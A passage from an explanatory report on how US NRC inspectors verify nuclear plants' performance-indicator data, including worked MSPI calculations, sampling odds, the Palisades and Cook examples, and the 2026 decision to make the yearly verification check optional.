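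Comparing the count with event reports cannot reveal a failure that staff did not recognise as reportable. If engineers wrongly conclude that a degraded system still works, the licensee may file no event report and count no failure, so the two numbers will match. In 2004 the NRC listed maintenance records and work orders as further sources for this indicator. The minimum check in the 2025 version was only to compare the count with reports under paragraph (a)(2)(v).

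Other inspections cover part of this gap. Inspectors sample plants' decisions about degraded equipment even when they are not checking an indicator, and these decisions determine whether the plant files an event report. At Susquehanna, inspectors reviewed five such decisions in the last quarter of 2025, including one about emergency cooling-water components with less than the minimum acceptable flow.

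### Coolant radioactivity and leakage

For coolant radioactivity, the inspector reviews a sample of the laboratory's results, expressed as an equivalent amount of iodine-131. None should exceed the monthly maximum the licensee reported. If the licence limit is 1 microcurie per gram and the licensee reported 0.3 for June, the indicator is 30 percent, which is green. A laboratory result of 0.55 on 12 June would raise it to 55 percent, which is white.

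That result counts only if the reactor was running steadily. Radioactivity in the coolant can rise briefly after a shutdown or power change, and NEI excludes these spikes because they don't reflect the normal condition of the fuel cladding. Unless the licensee has its own definition, steady operation means at least three days with power varying by no more than 5 percent. The inspector therefore has to compare the date of a high result with the reactor's power history. Samples taken more often than required also count if staff used the method in the licence conditions and the reactor was steady, so a licensee cannot leave out a high result just because the sample was extra.

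The check can find a high result that the licensee omitted, a typing error or the wrong limit in the calculation. It would not find a reported value that was too high, because the inspector looks only for results above it. It would also miss poor sampling technique. To check technique, an inspector can watch a technician take and analyse a sample, a step the NRC made optional in the 2025 version. This shows whether the technician knows the method, but people may work more carefully when an inspector is present.

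For leakage, the inspector compares the daily measurements in the operating log or similar records with the monthly maximums that the licensee reported. The inspector also has to check which quantity the licence limits. At most plants the indicator uses identified leakage, which comes from known sources, but some, typically boiling water reactors, have a limit on total leakage instead.

Suppose a plant has a limit of 25 gallons per minute on total leakage and measures 13, of which 10 come from known sources. The correct value is 52 percent of the limit, which is white. If the licensee reported only the identified leakage, it would get 40 percent, which is green, even if it copied the 10 correctly from the log. An inspector can catch this by reading the licence limit as well as the measurements. If the instruments or the calculation behind the daily measurement are wrong, every record will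 contain the error, but watching staff make the measurement may reveal it.

### Emergency drills and facilities

For drill performance, the inspector checks the number of tasks that emergency staff faced and the number they completed promptly and correctly. Under the 2025 version, inspectors reviewed all real emergencies, all formally evaluated exercises, and a sample of other drills and training sessions. They also reviewed a sample of the failures to see whether the licensee had entered them in the corrective action program.

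One test is whether the crew notified outside authorities in time. The first notification must take place within 15 minutes of the emergency declaration to count as a success. If the forms show that the crew declared an emergency at 10:02 and made the first notification at 10:19, the licensee should have recorded a failure.

The inspector has to check the total number of tasks as well as the number of failures. If staff succeeded in 89 of 100 tasks, the indicator is 89 percent, which is white. If the licensee leaves two of the failed tasks out of its count, it reports 89 of 98, or 90.8 percent, which is green. To catch this, the inspector has to work out from the drill scenarios how many tasks the crews faced instead of relying on the plant's list of results.

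Whether a crew classified an event correctly is partly a matter of judgement, and the plant's own evaluators make that judgement in most drills. In 2004 the NRC told inspectors to accept the plant's critiques for most of the data if the sample they checked was accurate. Inspectors have independent evidence only for the sessions they attend, where they can compare their own observations with the plant's scores. At Susquehanna, they watched two simulator sessions in October and November 2025 in which the scenario called for declaring a general emergency, the most serious class.

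For drill participation, the inspector uses the full staff list to check that the licensee included everyone in the key emergency positions, because leaving out people who have not taken part raises the percentage. The inspector also compares a sample of names with attendance records, which can show that someone was present but not how much they did.

For emergency-facility readiness, the inspector searches the corrective action program for outages that met the definition. The search can reveal an outage that the licensee did not count or a substitute that staff never put in place. An outage must last more than 168 hours, counted from when staff discover the fault, so if equipment failed unnoticed months earlier, the time before a test reveals the failure does not count.

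### Radiation exposure and releases

To check the indicator for worker exposure, inspectors search the corrective action program and other records for events that should have counted. They also review the records of workers leaving the radiologically controlled area, pick out those who received more than 100 millirem on one entry (the annual limit for a worker is 5,000 millirem), and examine ten or more of those cases.

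For each of these workers, the inspector compares the dose with the radiation work permit, which sets the conditions for a job. A dose of 140 millirem may be normal if the permit allowed for it. If it did not, the inspector checks that the plant recorded and counted the dose as an unplanned exposure. During tours, resident inspectors also check that doors to the most dangerous areas are locked, because an unlocked door may count as a lapse even if nobody received a dose.

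The exit check works even if nobody at the plant has recognised a problem, because staff collect dose readings for every worker who enters. However, the readings usually come from dosimeters that measure radiation reaching the body from outside, not the dose from radioactive material that a worker has inhaled.

An inspection at the Palisades plant in Michigan shows how both parts of the check could miss an unplanned dose. The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026) covers a radiation protection inspection, not an indicator check, done while the plant was preparing to restart and had no fuel in its reactor. In February 2026, workers were repairing fuel-handling equipment in a pit. On two days, airborne radioactivity there reached 173 and 469 times the derived air concentration, the level that would give an unprotected worker the annual limit over a full working year.

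The workers wore respirators and personal air samplers, which collect particles near the face so that staff can estimate the inhaled dose. Plant procedures required a dose calculation for any result equivalent to 10 millirem or more. At 100 millirem or more, they also required tests on the worker and an entry in the corrective action program. Inspectors found a worksheet with 29 results above 10 millirem from various jobs since the start of the year. Staff had used it to judge whether the samplers had picked up contamination from something other than the air the workers breathed, but they had not done the required dose calculation for any of the 29 results.

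Five of the seven results the inspectors examined were above 100 millirem, and the highest was 690. Plant staff believed that some results overstated the dose, and they may have been right. The licensee began evaluating the results only after the inspection. The NRC nevertheless concluded that the failures in radiation protection had caused an unplanned dose of at least 100 millirem, the level at which an unplanned exposure counts towards the indicator. It rated the findings green because no worker had exceeded a legal dose limit.

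Someone checking the indicator would have looked for these doses in the exit records, which do not normally include inhaled material, and in the corrective action program, where staff had not entered them. The inspectors found the problem by watching work at the pit, talking to staff and then asking for the original air-sample records. An indicator check that included a few air-sample results would have been more likely to find it than one that relied on the plant's list of problems.

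For radioactive releases, inspectors compare the reported count with corrective action program records, event reports and the plant's annual release report. These can show a release that staff measured but did not count. A leak through a route with no monitor may leave no measurement, so the NRC asked resident inspectors to look for such routes during plant tours and refer them to regional specialists. Inspectors could also watch staff calibrate the release monitors, since a wrongly calibrated monitor would affect every record based on it.

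### What inspectors documented at Susquehanna

The Susquehanna inspection included indicator checks on both reactors. Inspectors verified the five versions of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index and the following indicators:

| Indicator | Period checked |
|---|---|
| Safety system functional failures, both reactors | 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2025 |
| Occupational exposure control | 16 September 2024 to 15 September 2025 |
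| Radioactive releases | 16 September 2024 to 15 September 2025 |
| Drill performance | 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025 |
| Drill participation | 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025 |
| Emergency-facility readiness | 1 January to 30 September 2025 |

The emergency-facility indicator was new in January 2025, so the nine months covered everything the licensee had reported on it by then. The guideline changed from Revision 7 to Revision 8 during the period checked for functional failures, so the inspectors had to use different guidance for each half of the year.

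The Susquehanna inspectors reported no findings or violations concerning the indicator data. Their report identifies the indicators and periods they checked, but not how many records they sampled, or whether or how they recounted each number from the original records. They listed 22 documents for the indicator checks and classed them all as self-assessments by the plant. In 2004 the NRC told inspectors not to substitute a review of the licensee's self-assessments for their own verification, but it left that out of the 2025 version of its instructions. The inspectors may also have used event reports, logs and dose records that they did not list.

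## Checking the calculated index of safety-system reliability

The Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) is harder to verify than the other indicators because it is calculated, so inspectors cannot compare it with a figure in a logbook. The licensee combines three years of equipment downtime and failures with numbers from the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, a computer model that estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core. Inspectors check the plant data and whether the licensee used the model's current numbers, but they do not check the model itself.

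The index replaced older indicators of how long safety systems were out of service. In a report on the index's development, the NRC listed several problems with the older indicators. They used the same thresholds for every plant, regardless of how much a system mattered to that plant's risk. They could also count a failure in a support system, such as cooling water, a second time against the equipment it cooled. The new index weights each plant's data by that plant's own risk and counts a failure only in the system where it occurred.

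### How the index works

The index estimates how much a system's recent performance has raised the yearly frequency of core damage above a baseline. In Appendix F of the guideline, the Nuclear Energy Institute defines it as a sum:

MSPI = unavailability index + unreliability index

Unavailability is the share of time equipment is out of service. Licensees measure it for each train, a group of components that together do the system's job. A plant with two emergency diesel generators, for example, has two trains of emergency power. Unreliability is the probability that a component fails when the plant needs it.

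Both parts depend on a coefficient called the Birnbaum value. For a train, it is roughly the amount by which the core damage frequency would rise if the train were always out of service. The licensee calculates it from three numbers in its risk model:

B = C × F ÷ p

C is the plant's core damage frequency, F is the share of that frequency that involves the train being unavailable, and p is the probability that the train is unavailable. If a train is unavailable 1 percent of the time and its unavailability contributes 2 percent of the core damage frequency, losing the train permanently would multiply that contribution by 100.

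For each train, the licensee then calculates:

unavailability index = B × (U − U₀)

U is the train's downtime while the reactor was critical, divided by critical hours, and U₀ is the baseline. The baseline for planned downtime comes from the plant's own record for 2002 to 2004, unless its maintenance practices have changed since. The baseline for unplanned downtime is usually an industry average from 1999 to 2001. If planned downtime is below its baseline, the licensee uses the baseline instead, so skipping maintenance does not improve the index. Unplanned downtime has no such minimum, so a train with few breakdowns can have a negative index that offsets a worse one.

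For each component, the licensee adds up the results for each way it can fail:

unreliability index = sum of B × (R − R₀)

R is the plant's estimated probability of failure and R₀ is the industry baseline. A pump can fail to start or fail to run. A generator can also fail to load, meaning that it starts but cannot connect to its electrical bus and supply power for an hour. The formulas for R are:

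- failing to start or load: R = (N + a) ÷ (a + b + D)
- failing to run: R = m × (N + a) ÷ (b + T)

N is the number of failures, D the number of attempts (called demands in the guideline), T the run hours, and m the number of hours the equipment would have to run in an accident. The constants a and b represent industry experience. For diesel generator starts they are 0.492 and 97.9, equivalent to about half a failure in 98 earlier attempts. Without them, a plant with no failures in 20 starts would have an estimated failure probability of zero.

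The licensee also multiplies the Birnbaum value for component failures by a factor for common causes, because a fault in one generator may also affect another. The generic factor for diesel generators is 1.25 at most plants and 3 at Susquehanna. A licensee can calculate its own factor instead.

The AP1000 and other passive designs have no MSPI because they cool the core mainly by gravity, natural circulation and stored pressure. They do not depend on the pumps and emergency generators that the index monitors. The index's baselines and failure rates come from plants that rely on that equipment.

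### From downtime hours to a colour

A hypothetical plant has two diesel generators and 24,000 critical hours over three years. Its core damage frequency is 1.2 in 100,000 per year. Each generator contributes 2 percent of that risk and, in the model, is unavailable 1 percent of the time. The Birnbaum value is therefore 0.000012 × 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 0.000024. The baseline unavailability is 0.0080 for planned downtime plus 0.0017 for unplanned downtime, the industry figure for emergency power, for a total of 0.0097.

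| | Generator 1 | Generator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planned downtime | 360 hours | 150 hours, raised to the baseline of 192 |
| Unplanned downtime | 336 hours | 24 hours |
| Total ÷ critical hours | 0.0290 | 0.0090 |
| Difference from baseline | +0.0193 | −0.0007 |
| Difference × 0.000024 | +0.463 in a million | −0.017 in a million |

The unavailability index is 0.446 in a million. For failures, the licensee pools the data from both generators. This example assumes each generator would have to run for six hours in an accident.

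| Failure | Plant data | R | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To start | 2 failures in 100 attempts | 0.01256 | 0.00500 | +0.00756 |
| To load | 0 failures in 98 attempts | 0.00189 | 0.00300 | −0.00111 |
| To run | 1 failure in 300 hours | 0.00973 | 0.00480 | +0.00493 |

The differences add up to 0.01138. If the same Birnbaum value applies to every type of failure, the common-cause factor of 1.25 raises that value to 0.00003. Multiplying 0.01138 by 0.00003 and by the two generators gives an unreliability index of 0.683 in a million. The MSPI is 0.446 + 0.683 = 1.13 in a million, which is white because it exceeds 1 in a million.

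Two other rules can affect the colour. The Nuclear Energy Institute limits the contribution of the most significant single failure to 0.5 in a million, so that one failure more than expected cannot by itself turn the index white. The limit applies only if the index without it would be no higher than 10 in a million. In the example, the limit has no effect because the largest contribution, from the run failure, is 0.39 in a million.

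The other rule is the separate performance limit on the number of failures. The licensee works out how many failures the industry rates predict, then the maximum:

maximum failures = 4.65 × expected failures + 4.2

The expected number of failures at the example plant is 100 × 0.005 + 98 × 0.003 + 300 × 0.0008 = 1.034, so the maximum is 9.01. A tenth failure would turn the indicator white even if the calculated index were below 1 in a million. This limit matters most at plants where a system has a low risk weight, because its equipment could fail many times with little effect on the index.

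### Downtime and failures

Under the version of the verification procedure that took effect in 2025, NRC inspectors sampled each system's downtime hours. They compared these with the licensee's data sheets and with reports from the industry's data-entry software that show how the software derived the index. Operating logs can show when staff discovered a fault and when the train was ready to work again. For trains with many outages, inspectors did not have to check every hour and concentrated on unplanned outages and planned ones that had run long. If a train affected risk so little that many more downtime hours would hardly change the index, they only checked that the total looked reasonable.

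Unplanned downtime starts when staff discover the fault, not when repairs begin. If the example plant's staff discovered a fault in Generator 1 six days before repairs began but counted only the repair time, they would leave out 144 hours. The index would then fall from 1.13 to 0.99 in a million, which is in the green range.

Classifying downtime as planned or unplanned can also affect the index. Generator 2 had 42 fewer planned hours than its baseline of 192. If staff had recorded its 24 unplanned hours as planned, the planned total would still have been below the baseline, and those 24 hours would not have counted in the calculation. Staff classify a whole maintenance period by the reason it began, so an inspector needs to know what work started it.

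Licensees can leave out tests that make a train unavailable for less than 15 minutes, and some outages where an operator could restore the train almost at once. They must have a list of these short tests ready for inspectors.

If a train was unable to work for weeks before anyone noticed, those weeks do not count as downtime, but the licensee usually counts the fault as a failure if it was in a monitored component. Manual valves are not monitored. If someone leaves a pump's manual suction valve closed and staff find it before the pump has to start, the index includes neither a failure nor the time before discovery. The NRC has to assess the mistake through inspection instead.

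Inspectors checked the reported numbers of failures against the corrective action program and engineering documents for all monitored components in the system. The type of failure also affects the index. In the example, one failure to start adds 0.30 in a million, one failure to load adds 0.23 and one failure to run adds 0.39.

Whether a fault counts as a failure can require judgement:

- A fault that staff find before the equipment has to operate still counts if it would have stopped the equipment from doing its job.
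- A failure during a test after maintenance does not count if the maintenance caused it, but does if the cause was independent.
- A failure during a reactor shutdown counts unless an evaluation shows that it would not have mattered at power.
- A generator that could not have run for the full period in the risk model, usually 24 hours, has failed even if the index calculation uses a shorter time.
- The possibility that an operator could have fixed the fault quickly is no reason to leave it out.

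Plants also record failures under a separate NRC maintenance rule, but the definitions differ, so an inspector cannot just copy those records. The NRC recommended that inspectors note failures and outages throughout the year, as they found them in daily reviews and other inspections. They could then compare their notes with the licensee's totals.

### Estimated demands and run hours

Licensees can estimate how often equipment starts and how long it runs in tests and normal operation, but they must count its uses in response to a real safety signal. If an estimate is too high, the same number of failures is spread over more attempts, and the equipment looks more reliable than it is.

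If the example plant estimated 125 starts and 375 run hours when the actual figures were 100 and 300, the same three failures would give an unreliability index of 0.54 in a million instead of 0.68. The MSPI would be 0.99, which is green.

The guideline might not require the licensee to correct this estimate, because it calls for an update only when the total for a group of components changes by more than 25 percent. If the plant had originally planned 125 starts and 375 hours and then reduced its testing, both figures would have fallen by only 20 percent.

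The NRC asked inspectors to compare licensees' estimates of demands and hours with the results of routine tests and with how operators had used the equipment. The number of tests should be steady from year to year, but other uses vary more. For licensees that reported actual data, inspectors checked that staff were adding up the demands and hours correctly.

### Baselines, coefficients and low-risk trains

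A higher baseline for planned downtime makes the same hours of downtime count for less. Licensees rarely change the baseline, so the NRC asked inspectors to review the reason for any change. A new type of preventive maintenance can justify a higher baseline, but a job that took longer than planned cannot. In a later ruling, the NRC agreed that a licensee changing its baseline should use critical hours from the most recent three-year period without a shutdown of more than six months, since a long shutdown could wrongly inflate the baseline.

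A low number of critical hours can also distort the index. A 72-hour outage is 0.3 percent of 24,000 critical hours but 3.6 percent of 2,000. The operator of the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska, which restarted in December 2013 after a long shutdown, asked the NRC in 2014 how to report the index in these circumstances.

The NRC suggested that inspectors sample risk coefficients that had changed by more than 25 percent and find out why. The cause might be a modification to the plant or a correction to the model. The comments that the licensee submits with its quarterly data must mention any change in the coefficients.

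The index is proportional to its coefficients, so if the example plant's Birnbaum values all fell by 25 percent, its MSPI would fall from 1.13 to 0.85 in a million even though its equipment had performed as before. A 15 percent fall would also turn the indicator green, at 0.96, but would be too small for the inspectors' suggested sample.

Licensees can stop monitoring the downtime of trains with a Birnbaum value below 1 in 10 million, under a ruling known as FAQ 15-03. The industry recommended this option, the simplest of five in the NRC's *Exclusion of Low Risk Trains/Segments from Unavailability Monitoring* (2014). Another option was to add a performance backstop for downtime. Excluding these trains has little effect on the index's colour, because a train out of service for the whole three years would add at most 0.1 in a million, a tenth of the amount needed to turn the index white. Licensees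 still count failures of the trains' monitored components.

Inspectors had to check that the licensee had excluded the right trains. Which trains can be excluded depends on the risk model, so a modification or a corrected error could make an excluded train important again. The NRC has since approved FAQ 20-03, which addresses resuming monitoring after such a change.

### When a new risk model takes effect

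A licensee uses the same coefficients for a whole quarter. If it approves a new risk model on 29 September, it must use the new coefficients for the fourth quarter, which it reports by 21 January. To check this, an inspector can look at the revision history of the plant's MSPI basis document, which lists the monitored equipment and the numbers used, and compare the coefficients there with those in the data-entry software. If the licensee missed the deadline, it should have established that the new model would make no significant difference to the index.

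Licensees may know about errors in a model long before they finish a new one. FAQ 14-01 limits how much error they can leave uncorrected. According to the NRC, it took effect on 31 March 2016 with some special conditions. Licensees have to evaluate the combined effect of known errors, plant modifications and certain findings from model reviews. If this would change a train's or component's Birnbaum value by a factor of three or more, they should update the index in the next quarter. They can use a supplementary analysis until the new model is ready.

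A plant can delay correcting smaller errors, even if they affect the colour. Suppose a plant reports an index of 0.6 in a million and then discovers that all its coefficients should be twice as high. The correct index is 1.2 in a million, which is white, but because the error is less than a factor of three, the plant can continue to report green until it updates its model.

### What stays unverified

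The NRC told inspectors that their review of the coefficients was not meant to be an inspection of the licensee's risk model. Inspectors with concerns about changes could raise them with a senior risk analyst, an NRC specialist. Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's guideline, if the licensee followed the method and used the right inputs, no one may challenge the index with a more accurate calculation from the plant's own model or the NRC's independent plant models.

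The calculation excludes part of the plant's risk by design. According to the NRC's *PRA Quality for MSPI*, the index needs only a model of core damage while the reactor is at full power. The Nuclear Energy Institute also excludes fires, internal floods and external events such as earthquakes. A generator that mattered mainly after an earthquake would therefore have too low a weight, and checking hours or failures would not reveal the error.

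In 2008, the licensee of the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan introduced an error into the test and maintenance values in its risk model, according to the NRC's *Cook PRA Error Affecting MSPI* (2016). The error made the MSPI coefficients less conservative than they should have been. Plant staff found it in March 2014 and entered it in the corrective action program, but did not separately tell the resident inspectors or mention it in the quarterly comments. They approved a corrected model in June 2015 and used the new coefficients from the third quarter of that year.

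In response to a question from the inspectors, the licensee calculated the error's effect. Correcting it would have changed some Birnbaum values by more than a factor of three, but every index would have stayed green. During those years, an inspector could have confirmed every downtime hour and failure, and that the coefficients matched the approved model, without finding the error.

Cook's inspectors questioned whether the licensee could leave its earlier data uncorrected, and stressed that the guideline could not override the federal rule on accurate information. NRC staff confirmed that the guideline did not require licensees to revise past data after correcting a model error, even if correct data would have moved the indicator across a threshold. They expected such cases to be rare and preferred to handle them individually rather than complicate the reporting rules. If inspectors found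 an indicator in the wrong colour band and the guideline gave no clear way to correct it, they were to consult NRC headquarters about the plant's place in the Action Matrix.

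## How much to check, and why the yearly check became optional in 2026

In the yearly check that the NRC ended in 2026, inspectors verified single-reactor indicators, such as the scram rate, once for each reactor and sitewide indicators, such as drill performance, once for each site. The NRC's verification procedure budgeted 19 to 23 hours a year for a site with one reactor and 25 to 31 hours for a site with two. The NRC had halved these estimates in December 2016.

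A site with one reactor had 17 indicators, so inspectors had a little over an hour for each. At a site with two reactors, they checked the 11 reactor indicators for each reactor and the six site indicators once, which left about an hour per check. An hour is enough to compare a year's scrams with the event reports, but not to rebuild three years of generator downtime or work through an engineering analysis, so inspectors sampled the records.

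The NRC's baseline inspection at a typical two-reactor site took about 2,000 hours a year, so checking the indicators used no more than 1.5 percent of that time. More checking, of old dose records for example, would still have left inspectors less time for other work, such as watching pump tests.

### What a sample can catch

Suppose that workers at a plant received more than 100 millirem on 40 entries to the controlled area in one year, and that staff failed to record two of those doses as unplanned exposures. The NRC suggested that inspectors examine ten or more such entries. If an inspector picks ten at random, the chance of missing both errors is:

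(30 ÷ 40) × (29 ÷ 39) = 0.56

The first fraction is the chance that one of the wrong records is among the 30 that the inspector does not open. The second is the chance that the other one is too. A larger sample does better, but each extra ten records adds less than the ten before:

| Records checked, out of 40 | Chance of missing both errors |
|---|---|
| 5 | 76 percent |
| 10 | 56 percent |
| 20 | 24 percent |
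| 30 | 6 percent |
| 40 | 0 |

The inspector needs to check 12 records for a better than even chance of finding an error, and 31 for a 95 percent chance. Finding one error is usually enough, since the inspector can then open the rest of the records.

This indicator turns white above two exposures, so two missed exposures would leave it green, but three would hide a white result. A random sample of ten of the 40 records would miss all three 41 percent of the time, so finding no errors in the sample is weak evidence that the records are right. Even if nine of the 40 were wrong, the inspector would see no errors about 5 percent of the time.

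Inspectors did not have to choose records at random. If an inspector correctly suspects that any errors are among 15 entries from a hurried repair job, a sample of ten of those entries has only a 10 percent chance of missing both errors. If the errors are elsewhere, the sample will miss them. A sample chosen on suspicion also cannot show how common errors are across all the records.

When the same mistake recurs, how often inspectors check matters as much as how many records they sample. If staff misread a definition and get two records in 40 wrong every year, inspectors who check ten random records a year have a 56 percent chance of still not having found the mistake after one year, 31 percent after two and 10 percent after four. If they check every two years instead, the chance after four years is 31 percent.

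None of this arithmetic applies to scrams. A reactor has so few that the inspector can check them all.

### From the ADVANCE Act to the staff paper

The pressure to inspect less came from Congress and the President. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to help deploy nuclear power faster, required the NRC to report to Congress on specific improvements to its oversight and inspection programmes. On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the agency to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to credible risks.

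Most inspection procedures give a range for the number of items to inspect, and the NRC had expected inspectors to aim for a nominal number within it. As a first step, on 1 July 2025, the agency told them to inspect the minimum number instead. The yearly indicator check continued.

The staff first planned to rely more on indicators. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), the staff's paper to the Commission, describes a plan to develop a new set of indicators that would cover more of each cornerstone, so that inspectors could do less in the areas covered. Industry representatives replied that the NRC already had access to plant data it could use without new indicators. The staff dropped the wholesale revision and turned to cutting inspections directly. It deferred any changes to individual indicators to case-by-case reviews starting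 in January 2026.

King, the NRC's executive director for operations, sent the paper, SECY-26-0014, to the Commission on 6 February 2026. SECY-26-0014 proposed to cut baseline inspection at a typical two-reactor site by 38 percent, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. Time for the group of procedures that included indicator checks, reviews of the corrective action program and follow-up of events would fall from 327 hours to 165.

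The indicator checks accounted for at most 31 of the 773 hours that the staff proposed to cut, or 4 percent. If the staff had kept the yearly check in full, the reduction would have been 37 percent instead of 38. The case for ending the check therefore depended mainly on whether it was worth doing.

### The staff's reasons and the costs they listed

King gave three reasons specific to the yearly check. Inspectors had documented very few violations or findings under the procedure since 2000. Most of those concerned how licensees validated and reported data, and very few moved a plant in the Action Matrix by changing an indicator's colour. Inspectors had also told the staff that the check took more time than its safety significance justified. King still described verification as fundamental to the Reactor Oversight Process and proposed moving its important parts into other inspections.

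The paper's wider argument was that plants had become safer while inspection hours had hardly changed. Comparing the early years of the process with recent ones, the staff found:

- about 60 percent fewer accident precursors a year, meaning events or equipment faults that the NRC's analysts classify as possible steps towards core damage;
- about half as many scrams a year since 2020 as in the first five years, despite a slight rise in 2023 and 2024;
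- about 70 percent fewer inspection findings above green a year since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014;
- 86 percent fewer indicators above green a year from 2015 to 2024 than from 2000 to 2014.

The last figure comes from the data that the yearly check was meant to verify. It is reasonable evidence about the past because inspectors were checking the data then. The same trend will be weaker evidence if the NRC uses it in a few years to justify keeping inspection low. The counts of scrams and precursors depend less on the indicator reports.

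King also noted that every indicator above green in the past decade involved a plant transient, a type of disturbance that inspectors will still follow up individually. Inspectors would therefore probably find an error in counting such events even without the yearly check. However, King's observation covers only the white results that licensees reported, so it would not include a plant that wrongly reported green for its emergency generators.

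The staff listed the drawbacks of the whole package together and gave no separate list for ending the indicator check. They thought inspectors might miss some hidden problems, less inspection could delay the discovery of early signs of decline, and more freedom in choosing samples could make practice vary across sites and regions. They also thought people might take the cuts to mean that important areas had a lower priority.

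In the past, the NRC's regions documented very different numbers of green findings. The gap was widest in 2013 and narrowed after the agency gave inspectors new guidance and training in 2015. Inspectors now decide for themselves whether to check an indicator, so similar differences could appear between plants, and the published colours would not show them.

### The Commission's decision

The Commission approved the staff's proposals on 25 March 2026, with changes. The memo recording the decision, Herrera's *Staff Requirements* (2026), does not mention indicator checks. The written votes of three of the five commissioners, Douglas Weaver, Bradley Crowell and Matthew Marzano, do not mention them either. All three approved the plan but wanted to change other parts of it.

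Commissioner Weaver agreed with the staff that better performance justified less oversight, and cited the falling number of indicators worse than green as part of the evidence (*Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*).

In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Crowell called the abandoned review of the indicators a missed opportunity. He had hoped it would lead to a data-driven approach suited to both existing plants and new designs. He also objected to the claim in SECY-26-0014 that inspection hours had stayed roughly constant. They had risen to nearly 2,400 a year per site between 2007 and 2012 before falling again. Crowell cited former NRC chairman Stephen Burns, who had recently accepted that the process needed updating but urged the agency to do it carefully. He also recalled a lesson of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, that the NRC had been too preoccupied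 with licensing new plants to pay enough attention to those already running.

In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026), Marzano warned that the changes together increased reliance on licensees to find and correct their own deficiencies.

The main disagreement was over the staff's proposal to end a different inspection, in which a team visited each plant every two years to review how well it found and fixed its problems. NRC inspectors had made 972 findings under that procedure in ten years, 12 of them white, but none of the white findings came from the team visits. Weaver, Crowell and Marzano wanted to keep the team, and Crowell argued that counting its white findings misrepresented its purpose. The Commission kept the inspection but cut it to once every three years, with two fewer inspectors and a narrower scope. The team still reviews the corrective action program, where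 an inspector would look for errors in indicator data.

The Commission also cut engineering inspections further than the staff had proposed, from every year to every three years. Crowell had opposed moving away from yearly visits before a thorough review. The cut may affect the indicators too, because engineering inspectors are among the people best able to spot a doubtful calculation that led an operator not to count a safety system failure.

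### What replaced the yearly check

The NRC put the changes into its inspection manual in stages between May and September 2026. On 1 September it made the verification procedure "Reference Only" and took its samples out of the baseline. Inspectors can still use the procedure as guidance, but the NRC no longer has to review reference documents periodically, so the procedure could become outdated when the industry next revises the reporting guideline.

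| Indicators | Until 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events, mitigating systems, barrier integrity | Once a year for each reactor | When a plant issue may have affected the data, with no set number |
| Emergency preparedness | Once a year for each site | Once every two years for each site |
| Radiation safety and security | Once a year for each site | Within the inspection programmes for those areas |
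| Any indicator that looks doubtful | Inspectors could look further | Inspectors may use one of their yearly in-depth reviews |

The first row depends on resident inspectors' plant-status time, the hours they spend keeping up with conditions at the plant. The NRC's *Plant Status* (2026) says that inspectors "should" check reactor-safety indicators when something happens that may affect them. For instance, if a reactor unexpectedly cuts power by more than 20 percent, the inspector may verify that the licensee reported it. The inspector may also check the leakage data after a rise in leakage, or compare the reported number of functional failures with the event reports.

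The NRC allows 804 hours a year for plant status at a two-reactor site. That time also covers control-room visits, meetings, plant tours and reading new entries in the corrective action program. Once inspectors have spent about half an hour gathering information on one issue, they are supposed to switch to a formal inspection procedure. That half hour is roughly half the time they previously had for each indicator.

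Inspectors do not have to record plant-status work in their reports, so a future report, unlike the Susquehanna one, may not show whether anyone looked at the data. The NRC still wants inspectors to document substantial problems with indicator data. Readers may therefore be able to count the serious errors but not the checks, in which case they cannot calculate an error rate.

The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026) provides for seven to nine in-depth reviews a year at each site, with 90 to 110 hours allotted for all of them. Inspectors "may elect" to devote one to indicator data when questions, discrepancies or other signs of inaccuracy arise. At about 12 hours, such a review could be much more thorough than the old check. However, it would take up one of the few reviews that inspectors also need for equipment failures, earlier violations and other problems, and the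 NRC tells them to do the minimum number unless there is good reason to do more. Inspectors must describe these reviews in their reports, including why they chose the subject.

Of the replacements, only the emergency-preparedness check has a fixed schedule and covers named indicators. King proposed it in February, and it took effect on 1 July. The NRC used to require inspectors to verify these indicators every year, but under its *Reactor Safety—Emergency Preparedness* (2026) they do so every two years. NRC's *Maintenance of Emergency Preparedness* (2026) allows 9 to 11 hours for the whole inspection, in which the inspector also reviews audits, agreements with outside emergency services, faulty equipment and federal reports on past exercises. The NRC kept its guidance on which drills and exercises to review, but describes the work as sampling, not a full inspection of each case.

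For radiation safety, the NRC's revised baseline has one procedure for refuelling outages and three that inspectors carry out every three years, one of them remotely. According to King, the remote inspection covers topics that inspectors had reviewed almost entirely on paper, including estimates of the dose from inhaled material. Inspectors at Palisades found unassessed doses of that kind because they were on site, and a remote inspector would have had less reason to ask for the air-sample records. Inspectors will still visit during outages, when much of the riskiest work takes place.

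The NRC's documents are not fully consistent on how optional the checks are. In the baseline programme that took effect in July, the NRC still lists verification of the indicators as one of three parts of the baseline and tells resident inspectors to plan periodic checks of a sample. It gives no number or frequency, and its list of baseline procedures omits the verification procedure. The September notice calls the checks optional. An inspector could use these instructions to justify regular checks, or almost none unless something goes wrong.

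### Whether few errors justify fewer checks

The staff's main argument, that the yearly check rarely found anything important, depends on errors being just as rare without it. Licensees may have reported accurately partly because they knew an inspector would ask for the records. Inspectors may also have missed errors, as the sampling arithmetic suggests they sometimes would.

The record since 2000 is not enough to separate these explanations. Every plant had the same yearly check, so there are no unchecked plants to compare them with. The halving of the hours in 2016 does not help either, because inspectors with less time would have found fewer errors even if licensees had made more.

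Crowell quoted an adage for new NRC inspectors, to "expect what you inspect". He was talking about the whole inspection programme, but the same reasoning applies to indicators. Most errors are probably honest, and a fine or a violation notice does not deter someone from misreading a definition. But an engineer who expects questions about an outage is more likely to write down when it began, and to look up the guideline before classifying it as planned. The chance of a recount also matters in the rarer case where someone is tempted to adjust a number to avoid an extra inspection.

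The legal duty to report accurately, the event reports and the resident inspectors still deter some misreporting. The yearly check probably deterred almost no misreporting of scrams.

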